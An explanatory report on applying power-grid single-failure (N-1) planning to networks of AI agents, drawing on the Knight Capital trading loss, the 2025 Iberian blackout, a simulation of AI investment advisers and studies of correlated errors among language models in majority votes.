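On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information, so Power Peg kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%.

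Knight had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the message "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block further orders. The risk monitor depended on a person watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened. But Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no automatic cut-off for the router, so the router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault.

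Suspecting the new code, the operators removed it from the seven healthy servers, which still had Power Peg underneath. Those servers then began to do the same as the eighth, so the attempted fix spread the failure from one server to all eight. An N-1 study that relies on corrective action therefore has to include the case where operators misdiagnose the fault.

Knight had reviewed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Advisor.ca reported that after the settlement, Daniel Hawke of the SEC said brokers should ask what would happen if each component in every system malfunctioned, and what would limit the damage. Asking these questions is very close to doing an N-1 study, except that a malfunctioning component may keep running.

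### Which of these a single-failure list would contain

| Event | Had a component failed? | Would it be on a list of single failures? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Not at the start; an exchange's order system later became useless for arbitrage | Only the loss of the order system |
| August 2007 | Probably one large fund had to sell its holdings | Possibly, but nobody had the data to calculate the effect |
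| May 2010 | No failure is needed to explain it | No |
| August 2012 | Yes, one of eight servers had old code | Yes, if the list includes servers that send wrong orders as well as servers that stop |

Knight might have passed the usual form of the test. If the eighth server had stopped, the other seven could probably have handled the orders. To find the danger, planners would have had to test what happened when the server kept running and gave wrong results. Adding this kind of failure to the list is a modest change, but it multiplies the number of tests because a server can misbehave in many ways.

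The events of 1987 and 2010 need a different kind of entry. Both began with an outside disturbance, bad news in 1987 and a large order in 2010, and the damage came from how programs that were working properly responded. Planners could still test for this by specifying a disturbance, such as a 5% fall in prices on a day with few buyers, and simulating every automatic sale that follows. Grid planners already do something similar when they vary their demand assumptions and include relays in their simulations. Like a relay, a stop-loss rule protects its owner by shifting the burden onto others.

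The obstacle to planning this way in markets is that investors usually keep their selling rules private, whereas grid planners have access to relay settings. In 2007, even a planner who had thought to test the failure of one large fund would have needed to know what all the other funds held.

### A simulation of AI investment advisers

Kohli, an independent researcher, published a simulation of this problem for AI advisers in October 2026. It models a service in which an AI agent reads the news, forms a view, proposes a portfolio, checks its risk and places the trades, for millions of clients at once. If most of these agents run on the same few models, they might all sell together. Using a greater variety of models barely helped in the simulation, though it might seem the best remedy.

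The simulated market has 20 large US stocks, whose underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. In the base case, AI agents manage 5% of the market's value and one provider supplies about 80% of them. Half of the agents have an automatic risk rule that reduces their shareholdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30% have one that halves a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%. The agents trade on the same day they decide to.

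Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading lowers the market over five days, and defines "tail liquidation" as the drop that only the worst 1% of such periods exceed. It was 1.4% in the base case, 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. It was about 1.5 to 2 times as large as with a conventional automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client only once a month. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, even when agents managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who monitored only volatility would have missed the problem.

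The table shows what happened when Kohli changed one feature at a time, using the same simulated clients and market conditions for each comparison. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (± 5) |
| More advice tailored to each client | +6% (± 3) |
| Large random variations in each agent's views | +12% (± 4) |
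| Trades spread over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| A cap on the agents' trading once it passes 20% of the day's volume | −35% (± 4) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (± 6) |
| The last three changes together, with trades spread over five days | −63% (± 4) |

More providers made no measurable difference to the market-wide falls because the agents' views mostly moved money between stocks. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's, so the market as a whole hardly moves. The market-wide falls came from the agents' similar risk rules, which made them sell all their stocks at once. Similar views still caused crowding in individual stocks.

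Spreading the agents across more providers did limit the damage when one provider was wrong, but not when all of them received the same bad information. Kohli fed the agents of a single provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider supplied 80% of the agents, compared with 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When all providers received the false view, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, however many providers there were.

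The three successful changes also work on different rules. Varying the settings reduced tail liquidation by 65% when every agent used a volatility rule, but had no clear effect when every agent used a loss rule. Spreading out the trades worked better for loss rules, reducing tail liquidation by 34%. The same paper had suggested the opposite pairing based on a simplified calculation, which included only how agents respond to their own effect on prices. In the full model, the volatility rules responded mainly to real turbulence that every agent saw. Choosing a remedy from a simple formula alone is therefore risky.

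The loop of repeated selling played only a small part in these results. Even in a deliberately severe version, with every agent under a risk rule and prices responding in full proportion to sales, the estimated loop gain was 0.06, which enlarges a fall by about 6%. Most of the damage came from agents reacting to the same signal at the same time. But the model advances one day at a time, so it can't represent a loop that finishes within minutes, like the one in 2010.

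The result also depends on the other investors, whom the model represents only with a formula for how prices respond to sales. In one test, Kohli made prices up to three times as sensitive to sales in volatile conditions. One of three simulated markets then collapsed completely, but all three survived with the combined remedy. Real arbitrage traders might buy, or they might sell ahead of the agents, as institutions did in 1987.

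Other simplifications make the 63% figure less certain than its confidence interval implies. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models, although he based the similarity of their views on measurements of real models. He also had to assume what share of the market AI manages, because no large-scale data on such trading exist yet. When he varied 14 of the assumptions, the combined remedy still reduced tail liquidation by 59% to 70%. It had no measurable cost to clients, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

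### Where other studies differ

Other recent research attributes more of the risk to the models. Kohli reports that Ross, Lo and colleagues (2026) found that trading agents built on leading language models behave alike, and more so as the models improve. However many models they mixed, about half the risk of using a single model remained. Their simulated market had only one asset, which may explain much of the difference from Kohli's results. Agents that made the same pessimistic forecast could only sell that asset, whereas Kohli's agents could move into another stock. Kohli's finding on providers may therefore not apply if AI advisers all forecast losses for shares in general.

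Kohli also cites a mathematical paper in which Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that investors cannot diversify away the risk from shared models, and that someone therefore has to prevent it. He agrees that adding providers doesn't stop market-wide selling, but thinks prevention should focus on the risk rules.

Kohli also differs from Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) on how severe crises would become. By his summary, they used game theory to argue that AI makes financial crises faster and more severe. Kohli replayed seven past declines with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the sudden crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined remedy. But they made the low point of the 2008 crisis about 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before the market reached the bottom. In his model, the danger is greatest in fast crashes,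 when the agents have no time to recover before the low point.

These remedies may also help agent networks, which have the same kind of automatic rules. Suppose 1,000 agents all switch to a second model provider when answers take longer than ten seconds. They will probably switch together and overload it. Their designer could give them different limits, move their work across over several minutes, and cap how many requests the second provider receives at once. The same three changes reduced tail liquidation by 63%, though they may not work as well on a different system. The variation also has to be in the rule that makes the agents act together. When Kohli added large random variations to his agents' opinions instead, they traded about ten times as much, and the worst falls became deeper.

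## Where the single-failure test falls short

An N-1 study usually assumes that everything except the failed component works properly. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how much such a study can miss. About 55 million people lost power, in Europe's largest blackout since Italy's in 2003. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and published its findings in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports that many factors interacted and that no earlier European blackout had happened in this way. Power plants disconnected because the voltage was too high, whereas grid planners had mostly worried about low voltage.

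### How voltage can run away

Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that coils in an alternating-current grid store energy in magnetic fields, capacitors store it in electric fields, and both release it twice in every cycle. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow, which does no useful work, reactive power. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Large amounts of reactive power can't travel far, so operators have to control voltage close to where it changes.

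A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces is nearly constant, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a heavily loaded line produces 100 units and absorbs 160, so it absorbs a net 60. At half the current it absorbs only 40, so it produces a net 60. Anything that reduces the load on the lines therefore raises the voltage.

Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously to keep the voltage steady. In Spain, wind and solar plants had to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When such a plant disconnects, the voltage rises because the grid loses that absorption and the lines carry less power. If the voltage rises far enough to disconnect another plant, the process repeats.

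### From the first oscillation to the collapse

At 12:03, half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage started to swing back and forth about 0.6 times a second. Investigators later traced this to a fault in the controls of one solar plant. A slower swing between Iberia and eastern Europe followed at 12:19. Operators used standard remedies for such oscillations. They reconnected ten transmission lines, reduced exports to France, and disconnected some reactors, the large coils that absorb reactive power.

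The oscillations died down, but all three measures raised the voltage. The reconnected lines took load off the others, lower exports meant less power crossing Spain, and the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed reactive power. The operators began to reconnect reactors and asked another conventional power station in the south to start, but it needed an hour and a half.

ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), gives the sequence that followed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar power. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW of solar power disconnected in Badajoz. Within about a second of that, Spain lost another 928 MW of wind and solar power in five provinces.

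The loss near Granada shows this mechanism. The transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's own report. When the transformer tripped, the voltage at its substation rose from just under 418 to 424 kilovolts (kV).

Together the three losses came to 2,010 MW. The continental European grid keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the missing power alone should have been survivable. But the voltage kept rising and more plants disconnected. At 12:33:19 Iberia fell out of step with the rest of Europe, two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco opened, and by 12:33:24 the Spanish grid had collapsed. ("Stopping a cascade and restarting afterwards" covers how the two countries restored power.)

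The operators could not make the readjustments between losses that the North American planning standard describes, because they had only 19 seconds after the first loss and about one second after the second.

### Why each loss led to another

Spain's voltage limits left unusually little room for error. The voltage on its 400 kV grid could rise to 435 kV in normal operation, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Spanish plants had to stay connected for at least an hour at 440 kV, but only briefly above that. The normal operating limit was therefore only 5 kV, about 1%, below the range in which plants could start to disconnect.

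Some plants disconnected even earlier. The voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer was within limits when it tripped, and so were the last readings before the loss in Badajoz. Red Eléctrica suggests that transformers between the plants and the grid were still set for the low voltages of the preceding oscillations and adjusted too slowly. The voltage could then be too high on the plants' side while it was normal on the grid's side. The expert panel also found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs.

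Small generators, including rooftop solar panels, had been switching off in the minute before the Granada trip. Red Eléctrica can't observe units below 1 MW directly, so it saw an unexplained rise of about 434 MW in demand as homes and businesses drew from the grid the power their own panels had been supplying. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) notes that the reason many of these units switched off is still unknown.

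The equipment that might have held the voltage down was slow or unresponsive. Operators in Spain switch reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was in service. Only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the solar power was. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and faced no financial penalty for it.

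The parties disagree about which of these failings mattered most. Red Eléctrica blames plants that disconnected too early or didn't control voltage. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, describes a systemic problem with voltage control that had caused disconnections before that day. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for that review. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power companies over alleged infringements.

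### Emergency plans for a different emergency

The load shedding started when it was supposed to. As plants disconnected, the frequency fell, and at 49.5 hertz automatic equipment cut off about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants. It cut off more pumps at 49.3 hertz, and began cutting off industrial and other customers at 49 hertz.

Disconnecting customers is the right response to a shortage of generation. But customers also absorb reactive power, and supplying them loads the lines, so every disconnection raised the voltage further. More plants then tripped, the frequency fell again, and the equipment disconnected more customers. The designers had built the plan around frequency, with no way to respond to excessive voltage.

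One of the earlier remedies also made Spain's power shortage worse. To damp the oscillations, operators had set a direct-current link to France to carry constant power, so it kept exporting 1,000 MW during the shortage.

Even the official criteria for recording a voltage problem were written for slower events. According to a passage of the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. It would have had to stay that high for more than 30 seconds to count as a violation.

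Agent networks could have emergency rules with the same flaw. Suppose a business programs its agents to skip fact-checking whenever the work queue gets too long. This is a reasonable response to overload, but if the queue is long because a false claim keeps forcing agents to redo their work, skipping the checks lets the claim spread and makes the queue longer. The problem is probably worse for agents than for grids, because designers of agent networks can't use physics to work out a remedy's side effects.

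### Had the grid passed its N-1 checks?

The main argument for N-1 is that most blackouts happen after someone has failed to meet it, as in 2003 (see "When a failed part's work overloads its neighbours"). That argument is weaker if a grid can collapse while meeting the rule.

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), which presents the panel's earlier factual report, describes the most relevant check. A generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and another unit replaced it overnight. On the morning of the 28th, Red Eléctrica ran security assessments and concluded that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. ENTSO-E's two presentations don't state whether the grid met N-1, but the trade publication Power Peak Digest writes in its summary of the factual report, *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), that regional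 coordination centres had found no N-1 violations in operational planning.

So the grid probably met the criterion on paper, though the explicit statement that it did is second-hand. It is less clear whether the grid still met it at 12:32. By then, operators had made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. EPRI notes that contingency software typically runs every five or ten minutes and that rapid switching can outpace it. The reports EPRI reviewed, which did not include the panel's final report, did not document what tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

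Red Eléctrica said in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that the events of the day "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". Its full report numbers the failures from N-1 to N-12. The count includes the two oscillations, the generators that didn't absorb enough reactive power, and most of the trips that followed.

The rising voltage caused most of the later trips, so counting them separately makes the blackout look like more of a coincidence than it was. A planner who simulates one loss is supposed to include everything that protection systems would then disconnect. Under that rule, the Granada trip and the trips it set off belong to a single contingency. The loss of one 355 MW connection is an ordinary entry on a contingency list, and a study of it might have predicted the next trips if the model had included the plants' real protection settings.

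Red Eléctrica's model could not have contained those settings because, according to the same press release, its daily calculations always assumed that every plant complied with the regulations. Calculations based on that assumption will show a secure grid however the plants are actually set up. The blackout is therefore stronger evidence against testing with assumed behaviour than against testing single failures. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* similarly attributes the blackout to failures in the processes meant to handle voltage and oscillations, both of which are old problems.

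*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduced the cascade on a test system and proposed three additions to existing practice: an assessment of whether voltage control can cope over a limited period, guidance on when reconnecting lines is safe, and emergency coordination that takes voltage into account. All three extend the contingency study to voltage and to a timescale, both of which it had neglected.

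This problem is worse for planners of agent networks. A power plant has a rulebook, even if it doesn't always follow it, but no document specifies how an agent will react to every message, and the agent's behaviour may change when the provider updates the model. But a business can test the real agent in an isolated copy of its system, whereas a grid operator can't test a working power station by raising the voltage until the station disconnects.

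Agents that employees set up without telling anyone are like the invisible rooftop solar panels. They should be easier to find, because most have to call a model provider, which keeps a record of the calls.

### Why the largest failures matter so much

The N-1 rule treats every failed test alike, whether the resulting blackout would cover a suburb or a continent. This would matter less if very large blackouts were negligibly rare, as they would be if blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution, a common choice for quantities without extreme values. With an average blackout of 300 MW, about one in 28 would exceed 1,000 MW, but fewer than one in 100 trillion would exceed 10,000 MW.

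Real blackout sizes have a heavy tail, so the chance of exceeding a given size falls slowly as the size increases. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) found this in 15 years of North American records. The tail was close to a power law, in which multiplying the size by ten always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor. If that factor is also ten, blackouts above 10,000 MW are a tenth as common as those above 1,000 MW and about ten times as large, so they do as much damage in total. Preventing only the smaller ones would leave half the damage in place.

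In *Large blackouts in North America* (2009), Hines, Apt and Talukdar found that large US blackouts had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006. Extending the trend, they estimated that a once-in-a-century North American blackout would cut off 186,000 MW of demand, three times the amount affected in 2003. Extrapolating this far beyond the data is very uncertain, because several curves can fit the recorded blackouts but give different estimates for the largest ones.

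Researchers also disagree about where the heavy tail comes from. Carreras and colleagues attribute it to how grids evolve under pressure from demand. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, trace it to the sizes of cities. A few cities are far larger than the rest, so a failure that cuts one off causes a far larger blackout. If Nesti and colleagues are right, better planning could make blackouts rarer without changing the proportion that are very large.

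This limit should be milder for a network inside one business, because spending caps and restricted permissions limit the damage agents can do. But a model provider's customers range from tiny to enormous, as cities do, and an outage or a bad update can affect all of them at once. There is no public record of agent failures comparable to the blackout statistics, so any estimate of how likely the largest failures are would be a guess.

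### Too many combinations to test

Planners who test combinations of failures soon run out of computing time. A system of 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs, about 166 million triples and over 41 billion combinations of four. If one simulation takes a second, a single computer can test every individual loss in 17 minutes and every pair in six days, but testing every triple would take more than five years.

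Testing random combinations of failures wastes most of the effort, because few are dangerous (about one pair in 1,300 in Hines and colleagues' model of the Polish grid).

Eppstein and Hines (2012) developed a faster search, which they called "Random Chemistry". It works backwards from failures that are much too large:

1. Remove a large random set of lines, say 80, and simulate the result. If there is no large blackout, draw another set.
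2. Take a random part of the set, such as half, and simulate again.
3. If the smaller set still causes a large blackout, keep it. If not, try a different part.
4. Repeat until only a few lines remain, then remove them one at a time to check that each is necessary.

This yields a minimal combination, one that stops being dangerous if any single line stays in service. Because the set shrinks by a large fraction at each stage, the number of simulations needed to find each combination grows only with the logarithm of the number of lines. On the Polish model, Eppstein and Hines found 148,243 minimal combinations of two to five components. Conventional screening, based on how heavily lines are loaded or on distribution factors, would have missed many of them.

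A small number of components appeared in a large share of the 148,243 dangerous combinations. Strengthening a few components would make many of these combinations harmless, so planners don't need a separate remedy for each one.

The search can't establish that it has found every dangerous combination, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a completed N-1 study. It is also limited by its simulator. A search based on power flows alone would not find an overvoltage cascade like the Iberian one, however long it ran.

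Another approach is to treat the problem as an attack. Salmerón, Wood and Baldick (2004) used an optimisation program to find the components whose loss would do the most harm, assuming the operator responds as well as possible. This suits planning against sabotage, but the worst combination of losses might almost never occur by chance.

Agent networks can have far fewer distinct combinations of failures than grids, because agents can be interchangeable while each line in a grid has its own location. Suppose 1,000 agents fill five roles and the 200 agents in each role are interchangeable. It then doesn't matter which two researchers or which three reviewers fail, so there are only 15 different kinds of pair and 35 kinds of triple.

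That advantage shrinks once agents can fail in several ways. If each of 1,000 distinct components can stop, slow down, give wrong answers or repeat its work, each pair can fail in 16 ways, which makes about 8 million cases. Tests are also slower and more expensive, and each case needs several runs because an agent may respond differently each time. Testing each of the 499,500 pairs just ten times, at $1 a run, would cost about $5 million. The limit is milder than for grids when the workers are identical, but much worse when every agent has its own tools, memory and permissions.

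### Margins that demand uses up

A pass under N-1 doesn't show how close the system came to failing. The network with two detours ("How a grid is planned to survive any single loss") can securely carry 120 MW. At 80 MW or less, it also survives the loss of any two lines, because one remaining path can carry everything. Suppose the transfer starts at 80 MW and grows by 2% a year. By the end of the first year, losing two lines could leave the network unable to carry the full transfer, but it will still pass its N-1 study every year for the next 20 years.

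Planners have little reason to add a power line while the network still passes the single-failure test, so demand tends to grow until the network only just passes. Some engineers therefore argue that any safety margin beyond what the test requires is temporary, because the economy will eventually use it.

The OPA model, named after research groups at Oak Ridge, in Wisconsin and in Alaska, simulates this over many years. On each simulated day, demand changes a little and some lines fail at random. The model finds the cheapest way to supply customers, lets overloaded lines fail with some probability, and recalculates until the failures stop. Demand grows about 1.8% a year, and engineers strengthen the lines that were involved in blackouts.

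In the simulation, blackouts lead to upgrades, growing demand uses up the new capacity, and the grid settles where the two balance, becoming neither steadily safer nor steadily more dangerous. Blackout sizes then have a heavy tail similar to the one in the North American records.

In *Long-term effect of the n-1 criterion on cascading line outages in an evolving power transmission grid*, Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008) compared two upgrade policies on a simulated standard test grid with 118 buses. Under N-1 planning, simulated planners tested the loss of single lines as demand grew and reinforced the grid when it was about to fail. Under the other policy, they strengthened lines that had taken part in a cascade. The grid adapted to either policy and continued to have cascading outages. The researchers concluded that engineers should judge a reliability rule by the grid that develops under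 it over decades, and not only by its effect on today's grid.

In an earlier study with the OPA model, *Blackout mitigation assessment in power transmission systems*, Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2003) found that some measures against small blackouts made large ones more frequent. With fewer small blackouts to prompt upgrades, the grid ran closer to its limits.

These results come from a simplified model. OPA calculates power flows with the same kind of linear approximation as the distribution factors, so it doesn't model voltages and couldn't have produced the Iberian blackout. Its simulated engineers also follow one fixed rule, whereas real planners change their methods after a disaster, as the industry did when it revised the rules on relay failures. But the general argument doesn't depend on these details, because it requires only growing demand and an owner who would rather not pay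 for idle capacity.

Both conditions hold for agents, and margins can disappear far sooner. Electricity demand may take 20 years to use up a margin, while a business can double its agents' workload in a week. If a provider raises a customer's rate limit to create slack, the customer may use it to run more agents. Capacity is also quicker to add than on a grid, but somebody first has to notice that the margin is gone. Of all the limits of N-1, this one seems most clearly worse for agent networks.

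### What the rule still does well

N-1 can be worth keeping even if it doesn't prevent every blackout. The capacity it reserves also helps with failures that nobody tested, such as most double losses on the Polish grid. Because the test doesn't require probability estimates, a planner can complete the study, an auditor can repeat it, and a company that fails the test can't easily argue that the equipment failure was unlikely. The North American version also covers many losses that share a cause, so comparing the alternatives with a test that covers only one loss at a time understates N-1's strength.

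The test's main fault as an economic rule is that it leaves out how likely a failure is. In the triangle of three lines, keeping the grid secure costs $300 an hour. Suppose that without this precaution the failure of any line would cut off 90 MW for two hours, and that each megawatt-hour lost costs customers $10,000. Each failure would cost them $1.8 million.

In calm weather, each line might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The expected loss is 3/100,000 × $1.8 million, or $54 an hour, so the $300 precaution costs more than it saves. In a storm, the chance might be 1 in 1,000, which raises the expected loss to about $5,400 an hour. The precaution is then worth paying for, but N-1 requires it in both cases.

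A risk-based criterion weighs each contingency by its probability and consequences. GARPUR, a European research project that ended in 2017, proposed minimising total expected cost, including the cost of interruptions to customers, while keeping the probability of unacceptable outcomes below a set limit. Under such a rule, grid operators would relax some precautions on calm days and prepare for more than one failure in bad weather.

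Grid operators can also adopt the idea in part. Australia's market operator normally doesn't plan for losing both circuits on one set of towers at once. When lightning or a bushfire makes that loss reasonably possible, the operator counts it as a single contingency. This keeps the pass-or-fail test and changes only what counts as one failure.

A fully risk-based rule is hardest to apply to the events that matter most. When blackout sizes have a heavy tail, much of the expected damage comes from blackouts that have happened once or never, and their probabilities are largely guesswork. Anyone estimating the probability of the Iberian sequence the day before would have had to include the chance that many plants were violating their protection requirements. Owners who want to run closer to the limit can also choose optimistic estimates, which a regulator will find harder to challenge than a failed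 test.

The logs of a busy network can supply the probabilities of ordinary agent failures, at least until the model changes. A business could use these probabilities to decide how much to spend on each precaution. It would still need a fixed list for events that its logs can't contain, such as the first bad update from its only model provider.

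## Why duplicate agents may fail together

Duplicate agents provide redundancy only if they don't fail together. When one of three agents makes a mistake, the other two can outvote it, but not if one of them makes the same mistake. Agents are likely to make the same mistake if they run on the same model or read the same faulty document.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no question, and a short program called a voter returns the answer that at least two of them gave. Each agent is wrong with probability p. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

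3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term is the probability that exactly two agents are wrong, and the second is the probability that all three are. With p = 0.1, the sum is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, so the vote fails 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single agent.

Now suppose a quarter of each agent's failures have a common cause, such as a misleading instruction that all three received. The common cause occurs with probability s = 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 and defeats all three agents at once. The rest of the time they fail independently, with a probability q that keeps each agent's total at 10%:

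q = (p − s) / (1 − s) = 0.077

vote failure = s + (1 − s) × [3q²(1 − q) + q³] = 0.041

The vote now fails about 4.1% of the time. The common cause accounts for 2.5 percentage points of this, and adding agents cannot reduce that part. With five agents, the vote would still fail 2.9% of the time.

The voter can fail too, for instance by misreading the format of an answer. If it fails with probability v, the whole system fails with probability

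v + (1 − v) × vote failure

With v = 0.05, the total is about 8.9%. The business pays for three agents and gets a system little better than one.

Common causes of failure matter more as agents improve. If each agent fails only 1% of the time, a majority vote of three independent agents fails about 0.03% of the time, 34 times less often than a single agent. If a quarter of each agent's failures have a cause shared by all three, the vote fails 0.27% of the time, less than a fourfold improvement over a single agent.

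### A test with three models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied formulas like these to a working system. Its agents look up a chemical on the website of the European Chemicals Agency and return the listed hazard statements. The researchers gave the final step, reading the page, to three different models and kept each statement that a majority reported. Each model read saved pages for nine substances, ten times per substance, for a total of 270 calls. The researchers excluded three calls because of server errors.

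| Who answered | Wrong runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. But a business that had tested the models beforehand could have used GPT-5-mini alone, with no failures and a third of the calls.

The vote failed only once, after one of the server errors. Gemini's answer was missing, so the voter required the other two models to agree, but one of them had left out a hazard statement. In power-grid terms, the system had survived one loss but could no longer survive another. Tunctürk and colleagues had not included the fallback rule for a missing answer in their reliability model.

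The researchers warn that the sample is small. They did not choose the nine substances at random, and ten readings of one page are not ten independent tests. All of Gemini's failures involved one substance, while Qwen's involved three others. Even if the two models' failures were unrelated, there was a 57% chance that they would not overlap. When the researchers counted by substance instead of by run, they could no longer distinguish the vote's performance from that of the best single agent. The models may also have known some of the answers from training. The researchers calculated that if the voter failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

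### Counting independent agents

A common way to summarise shared errors is the effective number of independent agents:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

N is the number of agents, and c is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail together. *PACE* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. Averaging N independent answers divides the variance by N, but correlation multiplies that reduced variance by 1 + (N − 1)c, which cancels much of the benefit.

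For 100 agents with c = 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about two. It cannot exceed 1/c, so a million such agents would also count as about two. In Saurabh Kohli's simulation of AI investment advisers, the advisers behaved like about two independent investors, however many clients they served.

The accuracy of a vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on the effective number. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that on open-ended problems the wrong answers may scatter, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

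Repeated attempts by one model can help, but only against some errors. Suppose a model gets each of 90 questions right 70% of the time. On each of another 10, it is right only 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 80%. One attempt at all 100 gets 65 right on average. A majority vote among many attempts gets close to 90, because it corrects the occasional errors on the first 90 questions but almost always selects the wrong answer on the other 10.

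### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Part of the excess may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

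Several newer studies measure the correlation directly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used models to judge which of two responses was better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

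| Study | Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six stronger models and five open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 |
| Guneet Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
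| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three models from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 (from the formula) |

Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

These results support the view that more capable models share more errors, but not in every case. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on Hossain and colleagues' main test, and their errors were the most correlated of any group. Their errors were also highly correlated on a second test, about safety. But the errors of three Gemini models, though much more correlated than those of the open models on the main test, were barely more correlated on the safety test (0.32 compared with 0.29). Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause.

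Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the correlation, because each one causes every judge that answers correctly to be marked wrong. If 2% of the key were wrong, otherwise independent judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would show a correlation of about 0.2. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key made little difference for the open models, but those models make many more mistakes of their own.

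Because models share errors, a vote among them often fails to beat its best member. Donghwan Kim tested 30 models in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) and found that a vote among three beat its best member in only 10% of possible combinations. The share was 19% when Kim chose the best member on one half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

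When all nine of Guneet Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel's verdicts overall. But nine independent judges would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially on unfamiliar or ambiguous questions. That seems right for those questions, but on ordinary ones agreement is still weak evidence that an answer is right.

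### Duplicate programs

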